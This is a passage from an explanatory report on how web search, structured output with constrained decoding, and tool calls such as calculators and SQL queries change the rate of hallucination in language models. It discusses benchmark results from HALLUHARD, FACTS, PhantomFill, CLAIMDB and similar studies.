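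The choice of sources probably explains part of the difference between the two models. Claude Opus cited far more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Encyclopedia articles are easier to open and report correctly than papers, so Opus's lower rate may reflect easier sources as much as more careful reading. A researcher might still prefer an answer that relies on the papers.

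### Later turns and more reasoning

In law, research and medicine, models made more errors in later turns. Fan and colleagues think that a model builds on its own earlier mistakes, which stay in the context. Repeated incorrect references can explain only some of the increase, because no model repeated more than about a fifth of the incorrect references from its first turn.

The follow-up questions may also be harder. The instructions for the legal conversations require a question that is "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles", which calls for details that a model is less likely to know. In programming, errors became less frequent in later turns. Fan and colleagues noticed that those conversations narrow from building something to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up. The relevant code also tends to be in the context already,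 whereas a narrow legal question requires the model to rely on memory or search again.

Reasoning before answering helped one model as much as search did. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with reasoning off and 28.8% at low effort. That 38% reduction is larger than the one either model got from search in law. The rate rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus's error rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level. Across the four fields, DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions had similarly high error rates, at 76.8% and 75.8%.

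A model that reasons more also tends to write more. Opus cited 734 different sources at low effort and 1,073 at high effort. Even with the limit of five claims per response, the number of claims checked rose from 1,184 to 1,454. The error rate was nearly the same, so about 650 claims failed at high effort, compared with about 550 at low effort.

### Why OpenAI's rates are so much lower

GPT-5 with reasoning failed 64.8% of the time on HALLUHARD without search. In OpenAI's own tests of the same model with browsing switched off, the rate was between 1.1% and 3.7%. OpenAI also ran these tests with browsing on. LongFact asks for long answers about concepts and objects, and FActScore asks for biographies. In each cell, the first figure is the hallucination rate without browsing and the second is the rate with it:

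| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing helped most where the model was least accurate without it. On the biographies, o4-mini was 34 percentage points behind GPT-5 without browsing and about 4 points behind with it. On LongFact-Concepts, where o4-mini made few errors without browsing, its error rate was slightly higher with browsing.

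Much of the gap between these results and HALLUHARD's comes from the difficulty of the questions. Fan and colleagues note that the older tests use topics the web covers extensively, so the facts appear many times in training data and are easy to find again. HALLUHARD asks for details from guidelines, court decisions and papers. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because half of HALLUHARD's research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and GPT-5 with reasoning failed on 87.3% of its research claims.

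OpenAI's tests measure whether a claim is factually correct, whereas a true claim still fails on HALLUHARD if its citation is faulty.

Search comes closest to solving the problem on short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, according to Fan and colleagues. About 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong, so there is hardly any room for improvement. Without search, GPT-5 got only about half right in the trial by Kalai and colleagues. One successful search is often enough to find the answer, which is a single name or number that the model only has to copy.

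*Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a press report, cites OpenAI's figures for a slightly newer model, GPT-5.2. Up to 5.8% of responses contained incorrect information with browsing and up to 10.9% without. Browsing therefore cut the error rate by nearly half, compared with a 29% reduction on HALLUHARD. The report is a weak source because it also refers to scores of around 90% as "hallucination rates" on tests where higher is better.

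### Google's memory and search scores

FACTS uses different questions to test memory and search, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure how much search helps. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, got 30.5% right from memory and 73.2% with search, but some of that 43-point difference may come from the questions themselves.

The memory part has 2,104 questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users ask, kept those on rarer topics, and discarded every question that any of five open-weight models could answer without search. The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which need several lookups. One example is the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers identified only by their fights and nationalities. For this part, the researchers discarded every question that Gemini 2.5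 Flash could answer without search. For one group of questions, they also removed those that Gemini could answer with search. A model's scores on the two parts therefore depend on these different filters as well as on its abilities.

The scores are more useful within each part. "Wrong" here is what remains after right and declined answers:

| Model | Memory: right | Wrong | Declined | Search: right | Wrong | Declined |
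|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |

On the search questions in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro gave the most right answers, but Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong ones because they declined more often. The paper reports that the error rate on these questions fell by 55% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, counting declined questions as errors. Wrong answers alone fell by half, from 23.5% to 11.8%.

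All the models used the same search engine, so the differences come from how they used it. Searching more often did not make a model more accurate. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7 but got only 67.3% right.

Cheng and colleagues mention one comparison of answers with and without search on the same questions. They made about half of the search part by taking simple questions and replacing the main name with a description, so that "the birthplace of John Lennon" might become "the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". Before the final filtering, the Gemini models of the time answered 30% of these questions correctly without search and 38% with it. This 8-point gain is far smaller than the difference between the two parts suggests for most models.

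Questions that need several lookups are hard because every lookup has to succeed. If each one succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the model will find all three boxers' birth years correctly only 73% of the time, and it then has to add them correctly.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers particularly need reliable retrieval, since a court can sanction them for citing a case that doesn't exist. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools, which search a legal database before they answer. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The tests were run in 2024 on products built on much older models, so these rates are weak evidence about what the same companies sell now.

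Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from that study and had a language model write the other 50 from past bar exams. On this set, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with web search still failed on 33.0% and 35.6% of the claims checked. These rates are shares of cited claims over three turns, and the models searched the open web rather than a legal database, so the results don't show that general chatbots are worse than the tools of 2024 or that nothing has improved.

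HALLUHARD's standard for legal citations is also very strict. If any detail of the citation is wrong, such as the year, court or page, the whole claim fails, even when the judge can tell which case the model meant. A claim also fails if the case only partly supports the model's description of it. A one-third failure rate therefore doesn't mean that a third of the cases were invented. A lawyer would need to correct either kind of error in a filing, but can fix a wrong page number in a minute and would have to remove an argument based on a nonexistent case.

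Without search, both models did much better on legal questions than on research or medical ones. Leading cases and rules of evidence appear widely in textbooks and on web pages, so the models probably learned many of them in training. That would also explain why search helped so little in law and so much in medicine, where Opus went from 85.6% to 29.2%.

### When the search finds only part of the answer

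Retrieval can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have abstained. *Sufficient Context*, by Joren and colleagues, distinguishes retrieved text that contains enough information to answer the question from text that doesn't, and finds that partly relevant documents can have this effect.

Suppose a model without documents says that it doesn't know the invented company's 2025 revenue. A search then finds the 2024 report and a news article about strong orders in 2025. The model now has the company's name, its industry, last year's revenue of 42,300 and a reason to expect growth, but not the 2025 figure. It may answer "about $45 million", or give the 2024 figure as the latest one. The documents make it easier to write an answer, but don't make that answer much more likely to be right. Fan and colleagues found a similar effect in their side experiment when a model relies on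 memory, because partial familiarity with an obscure name encourages a guess.

An accuracy score can hide this. Take an invented test of 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| With retrieval | 60 | 30 | 10 | 33% |

Retrieval raises accuracy by 20 points here, but it also triples the number of wrong answers, which the accuracy column doesn't show.

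The published comparisons of models with and without search mostly can't show this effect. HALLUHARD leaves statements of uncertainty out of its count, so its rates don't show whether search replaced abstentions with claims. In FACTS, GPT-5 mini declined far fewer of the search questions than of the memory questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined more of them. The two sets contain different questions, so these differences can't be attributed to search alone.

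*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) tests part of the problem on newer models. Its 204 questions are about a metric that the target document doesn't contain, and it measures how well models resist fabricating evidence for that metric. It uses long texts at the beginning, middle and end of the context window. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable.

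The best of these models rarely invent a missing figure when they are given the document, though Opus 4.8 still failed nearly one time in five. The test doesn't ask the same questions without the document, so it can't show whether the document made the models more willing to answer. To measure that, a tester would have to ask each question with no documents, with documents that contain the answer, and with related documents that don't. Counting the wrong answers that appear only with the related documents would show how many errors partial evidence causes.

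## What structured output changes

Partial evidence can push a model to answer when it should abstain, and a form with compulsory fields can do the same. Programs often need *structured output*, an answer in a fixed machine-readable form, so that they can store a figure without interpreting a sentence. The usual form is JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a label. A *schema* lists the labels and sets the type of each value. For the invented company, it might require three fields:

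```
revenue_2025: integer
growth_percent: number
founding_year: integer
```

### From schema to mask

A developer can put the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it with *constrained decoding*, which blocks every token that would break the form:

1. Before the model writes anything, a program translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point.
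2. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
3. The program finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid object and sets the probability of all others to zero. This is the mask.
4. The program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

If $p(a)$ is the model's probability for token $a$ and $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, a permitted token's probability after masking is

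$$q(a)=\frac{p(a)}{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\sum_{b\in A}p(b)$$

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call $\alpha$ the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. The mask changes little when $\alpha$ is close to 1, but discards most of what the model would have written when $\alpha$ is small.

Suppose the annual report gives no founding year. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "not stated" and 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 to three years. (This example treats each answer as one token, though real years can take several.) An integer field permits only the years, so $\alpha$ is 0.10 and their probabilities become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The correct answer had the highest probability, but the output must now be a year the report doesn't support. If the software always picks the most likely token, it will return the same year every time, so repeating the question won't reveal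 the error.

JSON has a value for an empty field, `null`. Permitting it removes the pressure only if the model puts its probability there. Suppose that just 0.02 of the 0.90 belongs to `null` and the rest to phrases such as "not stated", which the mask still blocks:

| Answer | No mask | Integer required | `null` permitted, but the model prefers words | `null` permitted, and the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
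| "Not stated" | 0.90 in all | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `null` | Included above | Blocked | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| First year | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Second year | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Third year | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

In the fourth column, the model still makes up a year five times out of six, so the prompt has to explain what `null` is for.

### Tests of an empty option

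Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes, but without the text of any replies. The models had to describe the public reaction. They answered in prose, in a schema that allowed `null` or "insufficient evidence", or in a schema that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a quote. The table shows how often they made up a reaction:

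| Model | Prose | Schema with an empty option | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 behaved much like the model in the founding-year example, but these schemas were only in the prompt, so no mask prevented it from refusing. Haiku refused in all 40 trials with required fields, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. A required field can therefore lead a model to invent a value either because masking prevents a refusal or because the model follows the prompt's instruction to fill the field.

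The open-weight models are weaker evidence that the form causes fabrication, since most of them usually made up a reaction when answering in prose too. Enforcing the schema did not help them. In about 200 trials, five of these models never used the empty option for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, although the mask permitted it. Usman's scoring is also strict about sentiment, because 12,400 likes are some evidence of approval, though they are no evidence for a quote.

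The type of field also affects whether a model invents a value. In a second test, about customer calls with no transcript, GPT-5.5 picked a sentiment from a fixed list in all 20 trials. It never invented a quote, because the text field let it write "no quote available". An integer field for a founding year can't hold such a note.

A schema that sets a minimum length for a list can also force a model to add items. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents. One was an email with a single request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence of background and "Thanks, Alan".

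On 105 documents with nothing to list, the models still listed something in 34.9% of cases when no minimum was set. A minimum of one item raised this to 42.3% when it was only in the prompt and to 82.4% when the decoder enforced it. Allowing "N/A" under enforcement lowered the rate to 30.0%, so here an empty option removed the effect of the enforced minimum, even for open-weight models. One possible reason for the contrast with PhantomFill is that the instruction told the models to use "N/A" when the information was not available. The option helped less when a document contained some items but fewer than an enforced minimum of three or five, cutting the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%.

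When an answer fails the schema check, many programs send it back to the model with the error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were too short, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 10.0% to 69.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Such padding is hard to catch, as nearly half of the extra entries passed a check that their text occurs in the document when the minimum length was given only in the prompt.

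Small models may fail to choose "None" when they should, even when the prompt explains that option. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) had three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters choose from ten tool names or "None", in English and Korean. In four of the six combinations of model and language, the models correctly chose "None" less often when the list was enforced than when they wrote freely, by up to 29.5 percentage points. They did better on questions where one of the ten names was right, so enforcement seems to have pushed them towards giving a name.

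### Valid forms with wrong values

Even when the document contains the answer, a valid form can hold the wrong one. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. The models received all three as text, so the results do not depend on how well they see or hear. "Value accuracy" is the share of values that match the reference exactly. The table shows the model with the highest value accuracy on each source:

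| Source | Records | Best model | Valid output | Value accuracy | With credit for shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Scanned documents | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

Most models produced valid objects almost every time on the Wikipedia text. GPT-5.4 did so 99.9% of the time, but it got the whole object right only 48.6% of the time.

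Exact matching makes the models look worse than they are. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference says "American", and a correct list in a different order gets no points for the items out of place. The measure in the last column is more forgiving, but it also gives partial credit for real errors. In one transcript the target market was "15 to 35 years" and a model wrote "25 to 35", which would score 0.57 of a point for its shared words. The true accuracy probably lies between the two columns. The researchers' company made one of the ranked models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.

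Singh and colleagues tested enforcement with only three models and the 115 transcripts. It changed value accuracy by between −0.007 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes mostly reflect validity, because an invalid object scores zero for all its values. Dividing value accuracy by the share of valid objects gives a rough accuracy for the readable answers:

| Model | Valid, not enforced | Valid, enforced | Accuracy if valid, not enforced | Accuracy if valid, enforced |
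|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 27.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 24.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Enforcement hardly affected how many values were right in readable answers. It should have made every object valid, but it didn't. This may be because the test limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, and an object that is cut off partway is invalid.

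### Schemas with hundreds of fields

With longer forms, models again produce the malformed output that enforcement is meant to prevent. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, asked six leading models to fill in schemas from 35 PDF documents, first with the schema only in the prompt. The models returned valid objects in 107 of 210 attempts. None came from the seven company filings, whose schema has 369 fields and needs about 24,000 tokens of output. Of the 103 failures, 41 were empty replies, 31 had a stray comma, and 20 occurred because loan agreements exceeded Claude's 100-page limit.

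Masking can prevent errors such as a stray comma, but the number of valid objects fell by 30, to 77, when the researchers switched on the providers' own enforcement modes. All the providers rejected the schema for CVs, which accounts for 26 of the lost objects. On the other schemas, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On research papers, GPT-5.2 went from 6.2% to 51.0% of fields correct, while both Claude models dropped to zero. The result therefore reflects which schemas the providers accept more than what masking does to a model.

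Ferguson and colleagues also report that GPT-5's score on the loan agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, and suggest that enforcing the format uses capacity the model needs to read the document. That is doubtful, because the program that applies the mask runs outside the model. Every field in an invalid object counts as wrong, so two failed documents out of ten would explain the whole drop.

### Whether constraints make values worse

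The clearest evidence of harm comes from small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) compares asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema with room only for the answer. Across three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, enforcement raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. But the 19.7% includes right answers in objects that a program couldn't use. If only usable answers are counted, accuracy was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it.

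The drop in accuracy in Ray's calendar test is harder to explain away. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were in a valid format with and without enforcement, but enforcing the format cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. For example, when asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model booked 180 minutes.

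*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found the opposite effect in five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Enforcing the schema made every object valid and raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 77.1% to as much as 98.6%. It also corrected an error by two models that had written a receipt's price as the text "4.98" instead of the number 4.98. But it could not add a step that a model had overlooked. When asked to search the web and then send an email, Qwen3-0.6B left out the email every time, which the schema allowed. Llama 3.2 1B included the email, but the body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

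Chavan's test has only 14 handmade tasks, so one task is worth 7 percentage points. Without enforcement, the accuracy scores were close to the shares of valid objects, which suggests that the scoring gave invalid objects little or no credit. If so, the gains in accuracy mostly reflect the gains in validity.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking is usually harmless. Let $P$ be the probability that the model writes the right answer in the required form without a mask, and $Z$ the product of the feasible masses at each step of that answer. With the mask, the probability is

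$$\frac{P}{Z}\ge P$$

because $Z$ is at most 1. The proof assumes that the grammar permits the right answer, and that the prompt, the required form and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. A required founding year violates the first assumption. The right answer is "not stated", and the mask reduces its probability from 0.90 to zero.

The proof also counts a right answer in the wrong form as wrong, which matters for the experiments. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.7% when the decoder enforced it. Only 0.2% of its unenforced outputs could be parsed. Nguyen and colleagues note that some models wrap a correct JSON object in formatting marks, which many programs would strip off. More forgiving parsing would probably have shown a smaller gain.

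If the proof is right, masking alone can't explain Ray's calendar result, unless the grammar blocked correct entries that the schema check would have accepted. This could happen because a grammar may require a particular field order or spacing that the check does not. An error confined to the duration also looks more like a narrow fault of this kind than a general loss of ability.

Other studies disagree about whether the request or the mask does the damage:

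| Study | Cost of asking for the format | Cost of enforcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax* | 3.9 points on average over six open-weight models | 1.6 points on average |
| *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) | Little or none in three open-weight models | 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points |

The second study used only 200 maths problems, and its 25.3-point figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B alone. Together, the two studies suggest that the performance loss from structured output depends heavily on the model, so developers have to measure it on the model they use. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss in the most recent closed models they tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than in free text, by 1.6 and 4.3 points.

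### Reasoning before filling in the form

A schema with only an answer field gives the model nowhere to write out intermediate steps. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. With the schema enforced, it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1 after the first step. When it could write an unconstrained draft first and then fill in the form with the draft in its context, it correctly answered 14. On GSM8K, this method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%.

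According to the paper, the draft raises the feasible mass, which is the total probability the model gives to tokens the format allows. A model that would normally begin with a sentence gives the opening brace of a JSON object a low probability, and a draft makes the brace a natural next token. But the draft also contains the working, which may matter more, since the answer 27 looks like the result of an unfinished calculation.

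The form can instead include a field for the reasoning. That field has to come before the answer, because a model writes in order and can't use reasoning that it has not yet written. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with free reasoning followed by a form, on a task that asks for the last letters of four names. The table shows accuracy with enforcement in both cases:

| Model | Reasoning in a JSON field | Free reasoning, then the form |
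|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

Free reasoning made a very large difference to one older model and little to the newest ones. Ray found an effect in the same direction in a small study of four models, where accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema and 40.7% when the models solved the problem first. Ray's advice is to "reason free, constrain late". These results also explain much of the dispute. Studies that compare free reasoning with a bare answer field measure the effect of losing the reasoning, while Nguyen and colleagues hold the reasoning constant and measure the effect of the mask.

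Reasoning first does not help when a field's format excludes the right answer. A draft might state that the report gives no founding year, and so raise the probability of "not stated" from 0.90 to 0.99. The mask would still remove that answer and rescale the remaining 0.01 of probability to 1.

### What structure removes, leaves and hides

The faulty answer about the invented company could satisfy a schema. The report has 90 pages, so the schema could require a growth rate, a reason and a page number from 1 to 90. The model could return 12.3, "new plant opened" and 14. Each value has the right type, and the page number is within range.

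| Error | Effect of an enforced schema |
|---|---|
| A missing brace or a stray comma | Removes it, unless the output breaks off |
| Growth given as the text "12.3%" | Removes it by requiring a number |
| A citation to page 214 | Blocks it, but may produce another wrong page |
| Growth of 12.3% instead of 14.0% | Leaves it |
| The new plant | Leaves it |
| A citation to page 14, on pensions | Leaves it |
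| An unknown founding year | Hides it behind a plausible number |

Range limits can improve accuracy. Requiring exactly four letters in the last-letter task raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%, partly by restoring letters that the model had dropped when copying its own result. But a limit can also hide an error. If a model cites page 214 of a 90-page report, the citation is obviously wrong. If the mask blocks that number and the model writes 21 instead, the reference failure becomes a content failure, and the reader has to open page 21 to find it.

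Structured output makes errors easier to check one by one. Ferguson and colleagues give each field its own test, such as an exact match for an identifier and a margin of 0.1% for an amount. They also treat an explicit `null` differently from a missing field, so they can distinguish invented values from overlooked ones. These checks require a reference answer or a person who reads the source, because the schema doesn't contain the correct values, such as what a company earned or when it began.

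## What calculators, code and database calls change

A schema can require the growth rate to be a number, but the model still has to calculate it. In a *tool call*, the model writes a request, another program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's context. Early examples include program-aided language models (2022) and Toolformer (2023). A calculator does the arithmetic correctly, but it evaluates whatever expression it receives, so if the model writes the wrong expression, the answer will be precise but wrong.

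### From request to answer

The developer first lists the available tools in the context, with each one's name, purpose and arguments (the values it needs). When someone asks how fast the invented company's revenue grew, a call to a calculator takes five steps:

1. The model decides whether to call a tool, and which one.
2. It writes the arguments, here the expression (48,210 − 42,300) / 42,300.
3. A program outside the model evaluates the expression.
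4. The program adds the result, 0.1397, to the context, where the model reads it.
5. The model writes "Revenue grew 14.0%".

Only the third step is ordinary computation. The model does the others by predicting tokens, and it can go wrong at each of them:

| Step | What goes wrong | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model skips the calculator and guesses | "Revenue grew 12%" |
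| Decision | The model calls a tool that doesn't exist and makes up the reply | An invented rate, presented as a tool's result |
| Arguments | The model copies 48,210 as 42,810 | 1.2% |
| Arguments | The model divides by 48,210 | 12.3% |
| Running | The program returns an error | Whatever the model writes instead |
| Reading | The model ignores the result and uses a rate it remembers | The remembered rate |
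| Prose | The model adds that a new plant caused the growth | A correct rate and an invented claim |

A tool's result is one more document in the context, so the model can override it, just as GPT-4o overrode the drug dose on an altered page. The model can also invent an argument for a tool call. If a stock-checking tool requires a part number and the user gave only the machine's name, the model can make up a number, just as it can make up a founding year when that field is compulsory. A made-up part number of the right length will pass a format check.

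### What a calculator can correct

A calculator removes the arithmetic error from the revenue answer only if the model gives it the right expression. Suppose the row below revenue shows operating costs of 38,000 and 41,040. If the model uses that row, the calculator returns 8.0%, which is the increase in costs rather than revenue. If the user asks for the increase in dollars, the calculator returns 5,910, and a model that overlooks "in thousands" may report $5,910 instead of $5.91 million. Mixed units are easier to notice, because with 2025 revenue in millions and 2024 revenue in thousands, the calculator returns a fall of 99.9%.

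The benefit therefore depends on how many errors are arithmetic. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $s$ the share of those that only need correct arithmetic, and $n$ the share of all answers that the tool newly spoils. With a calculator, the error rate becomes

$$e'=(1-s)\,e+n$$

In FinMMDocR's sample of errors on financial documents, $s$ was only 5%. If a model got 20% of such questions wrong, a perfect calculator would lower that to 19%. Using the calculator would do net harm if it also turned more than 1% of all answers from right to wrong. The gain should be larger on FinChain's short problems, where arithmetic was a main source of error. A calculator doesn't supply the formula, though. In the tests by Tong and colleagues, models did much better when they had the formula, and a calculator would have left most of that gap.

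Unlike a calculator, code can read figures from a file, so the model can write code to look up the revenue in the 2025 column instead of copying a number such as 48,210 digit by digit. The model still chooses the row, year and formula, and if it divides by the wrong year's revenue, the program runs without an error message.

### Checking claims against a database

A tool helps most when the data is too large to fit in the context. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 30 models could check claims against 80 real databases. The database behind a claim holds, on average, 11 tables and 4.6 million records, which would be about 110 million tokens as text, far more than any of the models can read. Their only tool ran queries in the database language SQL, and they could call it up to 20 times per claim.

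To make the claims, the researchers took questions with expert-written queries from an existing test, ran the queries to get the right answers, and had GPT-5 write claims that those answers support or contradict. GPT-5 also wrote claims that the database can't settle, such as one that most families in a small Californian town teach their children at home, when the database has no data on homeschooling. Three other models then reviewed the claims, and the researchers discarded the roughly 14% that at least one model objected to.

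GPT-5-mini, the best of the 30 models, classified 82.7% of the test claims correctly with the tool and 36.7% without it. Guessing would get 33%, because the three labels are equally common. The 46-point difference doesn't measure how much better models calculate with software, because without the tool GPT-5-mini had no data at all. To isolate calculation, a tester would have to put the same small table in the context in both runs and let the model use code in only one of them.

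The table shows the percentage of each kind of claim that five of the models classified correctly with the tool:

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Can't be settled | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9 | 93.4 | 67.3 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 74.2 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.0 | 4.8 | 98.2 | 36.6 |

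The top four models did much better on false claims than on true ones, probably because a wrong query makes almost any claim look false. If a model averages the wrong column, the result will almost never match the average in the claim, even when the claim is true. When the claim is false, the model still gets the right answer despite the wrong query, so the 95% overstates how often the queries were right.

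Few of these failures produced an error message. The database ran 93% of GPT-5-mini's queries and 99% of Haiku's without error, and queries that did produce errors were about equally common in right and wrong answers. Someone who monitors only whether queries run would conclude that both systems work almost perfectly.

GPT-5-mini also gave a verdict on 22% of the claims that the database can't settle, and Haiku on 32%. A query always returns something, and a number related to the claim may lead the model to answer, as partly relevant documents do in web search. The smallest Qwen model had the opposite fault and declined nearly everything.

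The best models averaged four to eight calls per claim, and models that made many more did worse. Theologitis and colleagues attribute the worse results to long sessions, in which one careless query can fill the context with hundreds of thousands of tokens. That surely happens, but the comparison is between different models, and weaker models may also need more calls because their earlier ones failed.

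### Fixed functions instead of free queries

A developer can reduce the number of wrong database queries by not letting the model write queries. In *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with letting the model write them at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company. Its databases have grown through small changes over decades, and the staff who ask about work orders or spare parts can't easily judge whether a generated SQL query is right.

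In the first system, GPT-4o wrote the queries. It extracted the user's intent, looked up similar example queries, and either adapted one or wrote a new one. A second step checked the table and field names against the database's structure. In the other system, GPT-4o could only choose from a set of functions and fill in their arguments. Each function contained SQL that experts had reviewed. A main agent passed the question to an agent specialised in work orders or equipment, which picked the function. If an argument had the wrong type, such as text where the function needed an integer, the program made the model try again.

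The difference in freedom is easy to see with the invented company. Suppose its sales ledger also lists refunds, which don't count as revenue:

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM ledger
  WHERE type = 'sale' AND year = 2025

get_revenue(year = 2025)
```

To write the free query, the model must choose the table, the column, the type of entry and the year, choose to sum the values, and subtract the refunds. This query leaves the refunds out, but the total still looks plausible. In the function, an expert has already handled refunds, so the model chooses only the function and the year. If each choice independently has a 97% chance of being right, the model gets all six choices right 83% of the time with the free query, and both choices right 94% of the time with the function.

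De Costa and colleagues scored the answers in two ways, and only one of them showed a clear difference. A language model rated them for relevance and for faithfulness to the query results, and the two systems almost tied:

| Rating by a language model, out of 5 | Free queries | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 4.50 | 4.55 |
| Relevance to the question and the data | 4.50 | 4.60 |
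| Faithfulness to the data | 4.36 | 4.40 |

Experts who knew the plant compared the answers with correct ones and clearly preferred those produced with the functions. The free queries often led to entirely wrong answers, while the functions consistently led to answers that were right or partly right. The model's ratings did not reflect this difference because they were based on comparing each answer with what the query returned. By that measure, an accurate summary of the wrong records is faithful, and so is an accurate statement that the search found nothing.

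The experts' scores appear only in a chart, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison may also favour the functions, because the company wrote them for common requests and the test questions may have been common requests too. Only one of the two systems had specialised agents, so they differed in more than the freedom to write SQL. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably write better queries.

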